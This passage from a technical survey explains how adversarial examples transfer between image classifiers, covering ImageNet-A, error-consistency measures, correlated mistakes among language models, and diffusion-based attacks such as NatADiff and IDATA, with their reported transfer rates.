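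In one experiment, 100 perturbations of each of 1,000 MNIST digits were tested on 100 networks that differed from the source only in their random starting weights. On average, a perturbed digit fooled 8% of the networks. This low rate is consistent with the earlier finding that the smallest perturbations transfer poorly, since the attack stops just beyond the source's decision boundary. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the average was 36%.

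They then attacked the same CIFAR-10 photographs with identical settings from two source classifiers, which again differed only in their starting weights. Both sources gave the same outcome on the targets 80% of the time. Most of this agreement came from images that fooled none of the targets from either source. Without those images, agreement fell to 27%, and to 14% when the target also had to give the same wrong class as the source.

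Prediction is probably easier than it looks from these figures. They exclude images that never transfer, so they don't count correct predictions that an image will fail, which would help an attacker decide what not to use. The test also compares two different perturbations of one photograph. An attacker could instead train ten classifiers, try one finished image on all of them, and use it only if it fools all ten.

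Katzir and Elovici don't report such a test, but their own results suggest it would help. On CIFAR-10, the share of targets that an image fools has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. For shares with that mean, the standard deviation can't exceed

$$\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.48,$$

and it reaches this limit only if every image fools either all the targets or none. Most images must therefore have fooled nearly all the targets or hardly any, and a few trial classifiers could usually tell the two groups apart.

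Trial classifiers would help less if the target were a different kind of model. When Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST images on 100 random forests, an image's success against the forests correlated at only 0.24 with its success against the neural networks. The average success rate was 74% against the forests, compared with 8% against the neural networks, which shows that a very different target can be easier to fool than a near-copy of the source.

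A company has an easier problem when assessing how exposed its classifier is, because it needs only a rate. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that testing every possible source is infeasible. They propose testing some sources that resemble the company's classifier and some that don't, then estimating the overall risk by regression. They measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same set of images from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar.

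Cox and Bunzel report no experiments of their own, so the accuracy of these estimates is unknown. The method also depends on whether the score captures the differences that affect transfer. Wang's two ResNet-50s would be a good test because they share an architecture but were trained differently, and perturbations hardly transfer between them.

### Song's two adversarially trained networks

The perturbation results seem to conflict with one of Song's. Images made to fool Madry's adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet by 5.7 points and that of an ordinary ResNet by 6.6. If adversarial training gives networks the same weaknesses, we might expect the adversarially trained ResNet to lose more.

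Wang's and Song's results conflict less when the same measure is used for both. Before normalising, examples made against one of Wang's adversarially trained classifiers fooled another only 5.8% of the time, close to Song's figure. Normalising raises that rate by dividing it by the success rate of direct attacks, which is low because attacks within 4/255 usually fail on such classifiers. Song's search has no such limit and discards its failed attempts, so it has no comparable direct success rate to divide by. In Awad's results, ordinary targets also lose about as many points as adversarially trained ones when the source is adversarially trained, much as in Song's test.

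The remaining difference may arise because adversarial training covers small neighbourhoods around the training images, so it may make two networks behave alike there but not where many generated digits lie. Song and colleagues also targeted one wrong class at a time, while the 5.8% comes from untargeted attacks, and targeted perturbations generally transfer less well.

Separating these explanations would require using the same GAN to attack both ordinary and adversarially trained sources, then testing the images on both kinds of target. Dunn's table comes closest, though its defended networks used certified training rather than adversarial training. Three of those networks were much better sources than the undefended one, which resembles Awad's finding, but the other two were only slightly better.

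## ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that many classifiers get wrong

Some ordinary, unaltered photographs are unrestricted adversarial examples, because people can name the object and a classifier gets it wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They used a ResNet-50 as the source classifier to choose the photographs, then tested other networks on them. If other classifiers also get them wrong, added noise and the quirks of a generator can't be the reason, because the photographs contain neither.

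### Choosing the photographs

The selection had five steps:

1. Choose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that confusing any two of them would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is glaring, but mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not.
2. Download photographs of these classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of wildlife.
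3. Run two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if either network gets any crop right, or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx.
5. Go through the rest by hand and pick clear pictures that show only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this adversarial filtration. They downloaded 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class. Of these, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 1,452 reached the shortlist. They picked 80 from the shortlist by hand and could have picked hundreds more. They estimate that their graduate students, who had memorised the classes, label about 90% of the finished set correctly.

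The table gives the accuracy of networks that took no part in the filtering. All of them trained on ImageNet alone.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

The first four networks get 97% to 98% of the photographs wrong. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, classifiers usually get 10% or less wrong. The error rate on the downloads before filtering would be a fairer baseline, since amateur photographs are less tidy than ImageNet's. Hendrycks's group doesn't report that rate, but the filter kept only the photographs that the ResNet-50s got badly wrong, which were 11% of the dragonflies.

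These photographs transfer far better than GAN-made digits. The newly trained ResNet-50 gets 97.8% of ImageNet-A wrong, whereas a network with the same architecture as the source got only 4.9% of Song's noise-free images wrong. The strict filter probably explains part of the difference. It keeps only photographs that the ResNet-50s get badly wrong, and small perturbations that only just fooled the source also transferred poorly.

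### Background, texture and colour

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers rely on the same misleading cues. Training links a whole photograph to one class, so classifiers can learn to treat anything that often appears beside an object as a sign of it. For example, they come to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds because the two often appear together in photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs can both learn this association, and a picture of a feeder could then mislead both.

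"Natural Adversarial Examples" also attributes errors to colour and texture. In one case, a network misclassified a picture as a banana with high confidence, but labelled it correctly once the colours were changed.

These are observations rather than measurements. The reported accuracies also don't show whether two networks give the same wrong answer, which we would expect if a feeder caused both errors. Some mistakes don't seem to depend on any consistent cue. For different pictures of a swimming alligator, the answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

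The evidence that reliance on texture causes these errors is weak. Hendrycks's group tested a network trained on photographs repainted with the textures of artworks, a method meant to make networks rely less on texture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 0.13 percentage points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

The evidence for background is much better. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, surrounded by clutter or in unusual places, such as a stingray on a beach. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the group tested classifiers on the contents of the box. (AdvProp, in the last row, is the training method that normalises clean and perturbed images separately.)

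| Classifier | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

ResNet-50 scores zero because the photographs were filtered to keep only those it got wrong, so almost any change to them would have raised its score a little. The other three classifiers were not used in the filtering, and they gain 11 to 29 points.

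Cropping also enlarges the object, so Li's group retested the ResNet-50 with the objects kept at roughly their original size. It scored 16.9%, which suggests that about two thirds of its gain from cropping came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. The ResNet-50 still misclassified three quarters of the cropped pictures, so the background explains only some of its errors.

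### Hard pictures or a shared weakness

Filtering with one classifier selects hard photographs, which other classifiers also tend to get wrong even if they share no particular fault. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 photographs, 9,000 are easy, and every classifier gets a random 2% of them wrong. The other 1,000 are hard, and every classifier gets a random 90% of them wrong. Keeping only the photographs that one classifier gets wrong leaves 180 easy ones and 900 hard ones. A second classifier then gets about 814 of these 1,080 wrong, or 75%, although its error rate on the whole collection is 10.8%.

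When many classifiers get the same photographs wrong, they share a weakness if people can easily recognise the objects. If people can't recognise them either, the photographs are poor or mislabelled, and we learn little about the classifiers from their errors.

Poor labels can't explain most of the errors. If the students' 90% is right, people and labels disagree on about 10% of the photographs. DenseNet-121 gets 97.8% wrong, so for at least 88% of the photographs, people give the correct label and DenseNet doesn't. Li's volunteers removed 127 photographs (1.7%) that showed objects from several classes or that they couldn't recognise even when they knew the label. Some labels were plainly wrong, such as "ambulance" for a picture without an ambulance. But because the volunteers knew the labels, they may have missed doubtful cases.

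Off-centre objects are also unlikely to be the main reason, because the filter discarded a photograph if the ResNet-50s recognised the object in any of the ten crops, which normally include all four corners. Small objects are a more serious concern, because shrinking a photograph to the classifier's input size can leave too little of the object to recognise. Li and colleagues point out that people can't recognise many tiny objects either.

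They therefore made a second set of 3,286 pictures, cropped so that the object fills about as much of the frame as it does in ImageNet. They left out pictures in which a ResNet-50 recognised the cropped object. Two people who had passed a test on ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled 600 of these pictures and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. The best network scored 49.6% on the full set. The networks did best on pictures that both people recognised and worst on those that neither did, so general difficulty explains some of the shared errors, but not why people did almost 30 points better.

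### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks get most of ImageNet-A right. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a family of networks that Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, and compares them with Google's SigLIP 2. Both work "zero-shot", meaning they choose the class name that best matches the photograph, without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Size of the image network | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
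|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 84.3% | 89.0% |
| 1.1 billion and 1.9 billion | 90.5% | 92.6% |

The smallest networks also receive smaller images, which puts them at a disadvantage when the object is tiny.

The training data behind such scores may include the test photographs. Li's group raised this concern in 2021 about earlier networks trained on images from the web, since ImageNet-A comes from the web too. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network that is less open to this objection because it learns from images without captions, so any test photographs among them came without their labels. The only labels it needs are those in ImageNet's ordinary training set, which are used to train a simple linear classifier that turns the network's internal representation into a class. It scores 86.9% on ImageNet-A.

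The high scores also partly address the doubts about the labels. Perception Encoder's largest network gives 92.6% of the photographs the same label as Hendrycks's group did, while DenseNet-121 gives 97.8% a different one. So for at least 90% of ImageNet-A, the newer network matches the group's label and DenseNet-121 doesn't.

Most of these failures were therefore shared by networks of a particular period, not by all classifiers. In 2019, someone who had tried the photographs on AlexNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 could reasonably have expected any other classifier to fail on them too, but would have been badly wrong about the best networks of 2025.

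The scores don't show that the newer networks have no failures in common. Hendrycks's group filtered with a ResNet-50, so the set contains that network's mistakes, and a better network's mistakes may lie elsewhere. Dunn's repeated contest had a similar result, in that the classifier learned from the old images but the generator kept finding new ones. A fair test would repeat the filtering with a current network and try the surviving photographs on its competitors. (A later method instead uses a diffusion model to generate new images that imitate ImageNet-A's errors.)

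Resistance to small perturbations doesn't make classifiers more accurate on these photographs. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP, an earlier network trained on captions, scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks's group also found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored lower than an ordinary one, at 1.7% compared with 2.2%. These results fit Dunn's finding that adversarial training made classifiers less robust to changes in coarse features.

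### Measuring how far errors overlap

Accuracy on a filtered set is a poor measure of how much two classifiers' errors overlap. A better method is to run both on an unfiltered set and ask whether they fail together more often than their accuracies alone predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call their measure of this error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which the two are both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated and their accuracies were $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected share would be

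$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the two always fail together. For example, two classifiers might each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
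|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

The two classifiers agree on 920 images, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.92$. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of images, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The error consistency is therefore $(0.92 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.56$. Both classifiers are wrong on 60 images, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

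The formula isn't useful on ImageNet-A when one of the two classifiers is the one used to filter the images. That classifier's accuracy is 0, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ and $c_{\text{obs}}$ both equal the other classifier's error rate, and $\kappa$ is 0 however similar the two are.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on unusual images such as line drawings. The networks agreed on which images they got wrong far more than chance predicts, even across different architectures. The highest consistency on the line drawings was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and the much shallower ResNet-18. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the average consistency was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a ResNet-50 and a person.

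This counts against the idea that some images are hard for everyone, because networks and people should then fail on many of the same ones. But the pictures were artificial, and on photographs, Li's networks did worse on the ones that people also found difficult.

Error consistency corrects for the classifiers' accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between photographs. In the hypothetical collection of 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard photographs, the two classifiers' errors are unrelated within each group, yet their error consistency over the whole collection is 0.72. Another weakness is that it counts two classifiers as agreeing if one labels a dog "cat" and the other labels it "lorry".

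### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two large studies of language models address the second weakness by checking which wrong answer each model gives on multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two models made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapt error consistency so that only identical answers count as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. If A and B in the earlier example were answering questions with four options, always with full confidence, and gave the same wrong answer to 40 of the 60 questions they both missed, they would agree on 900 questions out of 1,000. By chance they would agree on

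$$0.9^2 + \frac{0.1^2}{3} = 0.813,$$

because two unrelated wrong answers match one time in three. CAPA is then $(0.90 - 0.813)/(1 - 0.813) = 0.46$, compared with an error consistency of 0.56.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

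Better networks stopped making the mistakes on ImageNet-A that older ones shared, which is compatible with the previous result. A more capable model can avoid its predecessors' mistakes and still share its remaining mistakes with equally capable models. ImageNet-A can't measure that overlap, because its photographs were chosen with an old network.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

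Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They count how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The table gives averages over all pairs of models on two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer | 42.3% | 60% |
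| Expected from random guessing | 12.7% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point increase in agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture with a 7.6-point increase. After adjusting for both, Kim and colleagues still found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Some pairs may be more closely related than their names suggest. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim's group knew of no public link between them.

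As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with random guessing exaggerates the overlap, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If one of three wrong options accounts for about three quarters of all wrong answers, two models that are both wrong will choose the same option 60% of the time even if their choices are otherwise unrelated, which matches the HELM average.

Shared errors have consequences whatever their cause. In a third test, Kim's group had 20 language models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

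Even when pairs of models share this many errors, very few questions are missed by every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that only 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%, were missed by all 37 language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote among the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right.

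## Diffusion models in place of GANs

The photographs in ImageNet-A fool many classifiers, but Hendrycks's group had to sort through tens of thousands of downloaded images to find them. Some recent attacks are designed to generate such images with a diffusion model instead of the GANs that Song's and Dunn's groups used.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to an image until only noise is left. During training, a neural network learns to estimate the noise at every stage. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, the network also receives a prompt, and the steps operate on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

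Besides better images, diffusion models offer a principled way to steer the result. The noise estimate gives the direction in which the noisy image $x_t$ becomes more probable, and by Bayes' rule

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

Adding a classifier's gradient for class $y$ therefore makes a general diffusion model generate images of that class. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, point out that there is no comparable justification for disturbing a GAN's sampling, and that doing so often degrades its images. The justification for diffusion models holds less strictly in practice, because samplers usually multiply the classifier's gradient by a factor above 1 and so no longer follow the distribution in the formula.

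### AdvDiff and the hidden perturbation

AdvDiff, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, adds the source classifier's gradient. For an intended label $y$ and a wrong class $\tilde y$, each step follows

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) + s\,\nabla \log p\big(f(x_t) = \tilde y\big).$$

The left-hand term might push the image towards a tiger, while the right-hand term pushes it towards what the source classifier $f$ labels "toilet paper". The number $s$ sets how strongly the right-hand term pushes.

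An ordinary classifier can be fooled by a small perturbation to almost any realistic image. Its gradient leads to the nearest such perturbation, and the diffusion model resists any larger change, so the easiest result to reach is an ordinary tiger with a faint pattern added. Collins and colleagues generated images with and without the classifier's gradient and found that the two versions differed by little more than a small perturbation.

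One of their defence tests supports this. They ran AdvDiff's kind of guidance against a ResNet-50, with wrong classes chosen at random, and the network misclassified 99.6% of the images. When they averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, it misclassified only 35.2%. The average error rate of eight other classifiers fell only from 31.4% to 30.4%, so the averaging removed nearly all of the effect that was specific to the ResNet-50.

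The remaining error rate of about 30% probably reflects how often classifiers fail on Stable Diffusion's images without an attack, rather than transfer. Collins's group doesn't report that baseline, but the error rate is similar for all nine classifiers, including the source. Classifiers could fail without an attack because the prompt was only the class name, which can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

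The settings in this comparison may also have encouraged small changes, because the classifier's gradient acted only during roughly the last fifth of the denoising process, when the main shapes in the image are already settled.

### How NatADiff works

NatADiff tries to make the classifier fail because of something visible, as often happens in ImageNet-A. It changes the procedure in four ways:

1. **Estimate the clean image.** An ordinary classifier has never trained on noisy images, so its gradient on $x_t$ is unreliable. If $x_t = \alpha x_0 + \beta \epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the noise, the network's noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ gives $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \beta\hat\epsilon)/\alpha$. The classifier receives $\hat x_0$ instead.
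2. **Average over transformed copies.** The attack averages the classifier's scores over several altered versions of $\hat x_0$ before taking the gradient. Faint patterns that work only in one exact position tend to cancel out, while visible features of the wrong class survive.
3. **Steer towards the boundary between the classes.** Let $v_y$ be the change in the noise estimate when the prompt is "tiger", and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ the change when it is "toilet paper and tiger". The attack uses $(1-\mu)v_y + \mu\,v_{y\cap\tilde y}$, multiplied by 7.5. With $\mu = 0.2$, the combined prompt supplies a fifth of the steering.
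4. **Go back and repeat.** During part of the process, the sampler adds noise again and redoes each step several times, which gives the diffusion model a chance to repair the image.

If the finished image doesn't fool the source, the attack starts again with a stronger gradient, making up to five attempts.

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each version of the attack. One version chose the wrong class at random, and another chose the class whose name was closest in meaning to the true one, according to CLIP. The table gives error rates in percent for images made to fool a ResNet-50. Any wrong answer counts as an error, even when the attack aimed at a particular class.

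| Classifier | Real photographs | PGD | AdvDiff's guidance, random class | NatADiff, random class | NatADiff, similar class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 5.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 99.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 | 56.5 | 72.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 35.0 | 60.1 | 68.3 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 3.0 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 55.3 | 65.3 |
| Inception, adversarial training | 5.8 | 8.1 | 33.5 | 58.9 | 66.8 |
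| Swin-B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 30.8 | 49.0 | 65.2 |
| DeiT | 7.4 | 8.2 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 67.0 |
| Max-ViT | 3.8 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 45.3 | 64.1 |
| ViT-H | 10.9 | 10.5 | 25.8 | 36.8 | 45.3 |

The last four classifiers, all transformers, resist the random-class images somewhat better than the convolutional networks do. When the classes are similar, only ViT-H, the largest network in the test, does noticeably better. Adversarial training makes little difference.

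Excluding the source classifier, NatADiff's average error rates are 51.8% for random classes and 64.3% for similar ones. The average error on real photographs is 5.7%, but generated images need a different baseline. A small trial with a weak gradient provides a better one. The attack mostly failed in that trial, with the source misclassifying only 38% of 50 images, yet the other eight classifiers still misclassified 33% on average. If the ordinary error rate on generated images is about 30%, roughly 20 of the 51.8 points come from the attack, which is still far more than PGD achieves.

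The transformed copies increase the transfer rate more than the steering towards the boundary does. Leaving out the copies lowers the average transfer rate for random classes from 51.8% to 42.4%, while setting $\mu$ to 0 lowers it only to 46.7%.

Images made to fool ViT-H with random classes had the highest transfer rate, 70%, but Collins's group attributes part of this to poor image quality. ViT-H was hard to fool, so it required stronger guidance, which left visible flaws that could confuse any classifier.

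### Are the images like natural errors?

Collins's group compared its images with ImageNet-A using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features an Inception network extracts.

| Images | Distance to ImageNet-A | Distance to ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 94.7 | 58.0 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random class | 92.4 | 48.9 |
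| NatADiff, random class | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 95.9 | 51.4 |
| DiffAttack | 76.8 | 64.1 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than those made with AdvDiff's guidance, but this is true only when the wrong class is chosen at random. When it is similar to the true class, the images transfer better but are slightly further from ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs are. DiffAttack, an earlier method that alters the diffusion code of a photograph, comes as close to ImageNet-A as NatADiff does, but its average transfer rate is only 41.6%. Resembling ImageNet-A in this sense evidently doesn't determine how well images transfer.

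The distance also does not show why a classifier fails. Two sets could be closer together because they have similar backgrounds and clutter, yet fool classifiers for different reasons.

### One clear label or two?

NatADiff's combined prompt names two objects, but the definition of an adversarial example assumes a single true class. A ResNet-50 labels an image of a school bus beside snowbanks "snowplough", but the image has one clear label because the snow is only a misleading cue. If an image shows a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper, both labels are correct, so a classifier that outputs "toilet paper" hasn't made an obvious mistake. An image that blends the two objects may have no clear label.

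As $\mu$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the average transfer rate for random classes rises from 51.8% to 65.9%. But some images then contain both objects or only the wrong one, so the rate may be higher because the target classifiers are correctly labelling what is in the picture.

Collins's group kept $\mu$ at 0.2 because it saw neither problem at that value when it inspected the images. In a later study, people chose the wrong class for 7% of the images, so the problem hadn't disappeared. They could choose the true class, the wrong class or neither, but not both, so the study didn't measure how many images had two correct labels. Hendrycks's group avoided this difficulty by keeping only photographs that showed exactly one of its classes.

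Some of NatADiff's advantage over AdvDiff in transfer rate could come from images that have a second correct label. A fairer transfer rate would count only images in which people see the intended object and no other ImageNet class.

### Why images that keep one object may not transfer

In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) use probability to explain why visible features of the wrong class help attacks so much. They try to avoid such features in their own attack, which keeps one particular object, such as a specific long-eared corgi, but lets the pose, viewpoint and background change.

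They finetune a diffusion model on about 30 pictures of the object, most of them made by another image generator from a few photographs. They then use the source classifier's gradient to draw samples from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{concept}}(x)\; p_{\text{source}}(x).$$

Here $p_{\text{concept}}$ is high for likely pictures of the corgi, and $p_{\text{source}}$ is high for images that the source classifier assigns to the chosen wrong class. The samples are concentrated where both are high. The formula includes no other classifier, so another classifier may well label those images correctly.

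In a hypothetical example, the wrong class is "ambulance" and there are three kinds of corgi picture:

| Kind of picture | Share of corgi pictures | Source answers "ambulance" | Share of adversarial samples | Target answers "ambulance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Odd pose that misleads the source | 9.9% | 50% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Ambulance behind the corgi | 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 90% |

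The fourth column is the product of the second and third, scaled to add up to 100%. Almost all the samples exploit the source classifier's particular weakness, and the targeted transfer rate is about 1.7%. If ambulances appeared in 10% of the corgi pictures instead of 0.1%, the rate would rise to about 58%, because both classifiers respond to a real ambulance.

Zhang and colleagues combined 26 objects with 30 wrong classes, drew ten samples for each combination and kept the best one. The source classifier, a ResNet-50, assigned the intended wrong class to 97.8% of the 780 images. The rate was 59.2% when the diffusion model had learned from only one picture of each object.

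Transfer was very low. Nine other classifiers assigned the chosen class to between 1.0% and 2.8% of the images. The chosen class was among a classifier's five highest-scoring classes for only 3.7% to 11.5% of the images. These figures aren't directly comparable with NatADiff's, which count any wrong answer.

The transfer rates also come from selecting the samples on which the source classifier was most confident in the wrong class. Selecting the successful samples on which it was least confident lowered the rates to between 0% and 0.3%. Small perturbations showed the same pattern.

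Zhang's account explains how poor transfer can arise but doesn't predict how poor it will be, because nobody measured how much the classifiers' regions of error overlap. The effect of using more pictures is also hard to interpret. With one sample per combination, going from one picture to 30 roughly doubled the share of images for which DenseNet-161 ranked the chosen class in its top 100, from 26.7% to 53.1%. But the success rate on the source classifier tripled, from 26.0% to 81.4%. The gain on DenseNet-161 could therefore come from having more images that fooled the source classifier, even if each of those images was no more likely to transfer.

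### Two attacks on existing photographs

Two 2026 papers report high transfer rates from altering photographs. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and decodes it back into an image. The attack adjusts a photograph's code for 150 steps to increase the source classifier's loss on randomly resized and cropped copies. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255.

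*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the diffusion process itself. It takes a photograph's code part of the way towards noise, alters the code's coarse, low-frequency part, and then removes the noise. Because every step is reversible, the attack can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which cuts peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

The images Latent Transfer Attack made to fool ResNet-50 fooled eight other classifiers 88.7% of the time on average, and those made to fool VGG-16 did so 98% of the time. Encoding and decoding the photographs without an attack caused an average error rate of 10.2%, so the attack accounts for most of the errors.

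The perturbations are larger than the 16/255 figure suggests. The penalty is not a strict limit, and the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely an altered image matches the original, was 22.3 decibels. If every pixel change had stayed within 16/255, the ratio could not have been below

$$20\log_{10}(255/16) \approx 24.0.$$

Many of the images must therefore break the limit, and viewers usually noticed that they had been modified.

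IDATA's average transfer rates were 62.7% from ResNet-50, 43.0% from Inception-v3, 65.0% from Swin-B, and 56.6% from Mixer-B, a network without convolutions or attention. IDATA led the best competing method by no more than two percentage points each time.

Both groups argue that coarse changes transfer better because different classifiers rely on the same broad structures, but their own tests give this limited support. Restricting IDATA to low frequencies lowered its average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, and smoothing the changes in Latent Transfer Attack lowered it from 98.2% to 89.9%. Both restrictions also made the changes less visible, so success may have dropped only because larger changes usually work better.

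The three studies that use ordinary untargeted counts all tested DiffAttack, so its results show how comparable their figures are. The table gives error rates for Inception-v3 on images made to fool ResNet-50.

| Study | Unaltered photographs | DiffAttack | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 7.6% | 47.1% | 68.3% (similar class) |
| Shaar and colleagues | – | 47.0% | 82.9% |
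| Pan and colleagues | 19.5% | 69.0% | 71.3% |

DiffAttack's rate is 22 points higher in Pan's study than in the other two studies. Inception-v3 also misclassifies more unaltered photographs there, perhaps because Pan's group resized them to 224 pixels instead of the usual 299. IDATA's 71.3% therefore doesn't show that it transfers better than NatADiff. Compared with DiffAttack in the same study, NatADiff's rate is 21 points higher and IDATA's is only 2 points higher.

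### Training a generator or steering a finished one

Dunn's method, AGN and AT-GAN train a generator to fool a classifier. None of these diffusion attacks does that, so they are closer to Song's search, which leaves the generator fixed.

| Method | Training for the attack | What changes for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn's method, AGN, AT-GAN | Generator trained to fool the source | A new latent code, with no search |
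| AdvDiff's guidance, NatADiff | None, with a finished diffusion model | The path from noise to image |
| Concept-based attack | Diffusion model finetuned on one object, without the source | The path from noise to image |
| Latent Transfer Attack, IDATA | None, with finished Stable Diffusion components | The code of a photograph |

An attacker who steers a trained diffusion model can switch to another source classifier without retraining, but the steering has to be computed for every image. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image, compared with 13.5 seconds for AdvDiff's guidance and 0.3 seconds for PGD. The concept-based attack needs about eight hours of finetuning for each object and then 75 seconds per image.

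## Whether people still see the intended object

People need to check that an image still shows the intended object before an attack can be counted as successful or as transferring to another classifier. If the object has changed, two classifiers that correctly recognise the new one can appear to share a failure, as with Dunn's unchecked digits.

Suppose a share $c$ of the images that fool the source now clearly show another class. The target recognises the new class in a share $a$ of these, and gets a share $t$ of the other images wrong. The measured transfer rate is

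$$ca + (1-c)\,t.$$

With $c = 0.2$, $a = 0.95$ and $t = 0.05$, the measured rate is 23%, although the target fails on only 5% of the images that kept their class. A more accurate target would have a higher $a$, so it would look easier to fool. Estimating $c$ requires people to judge the images.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

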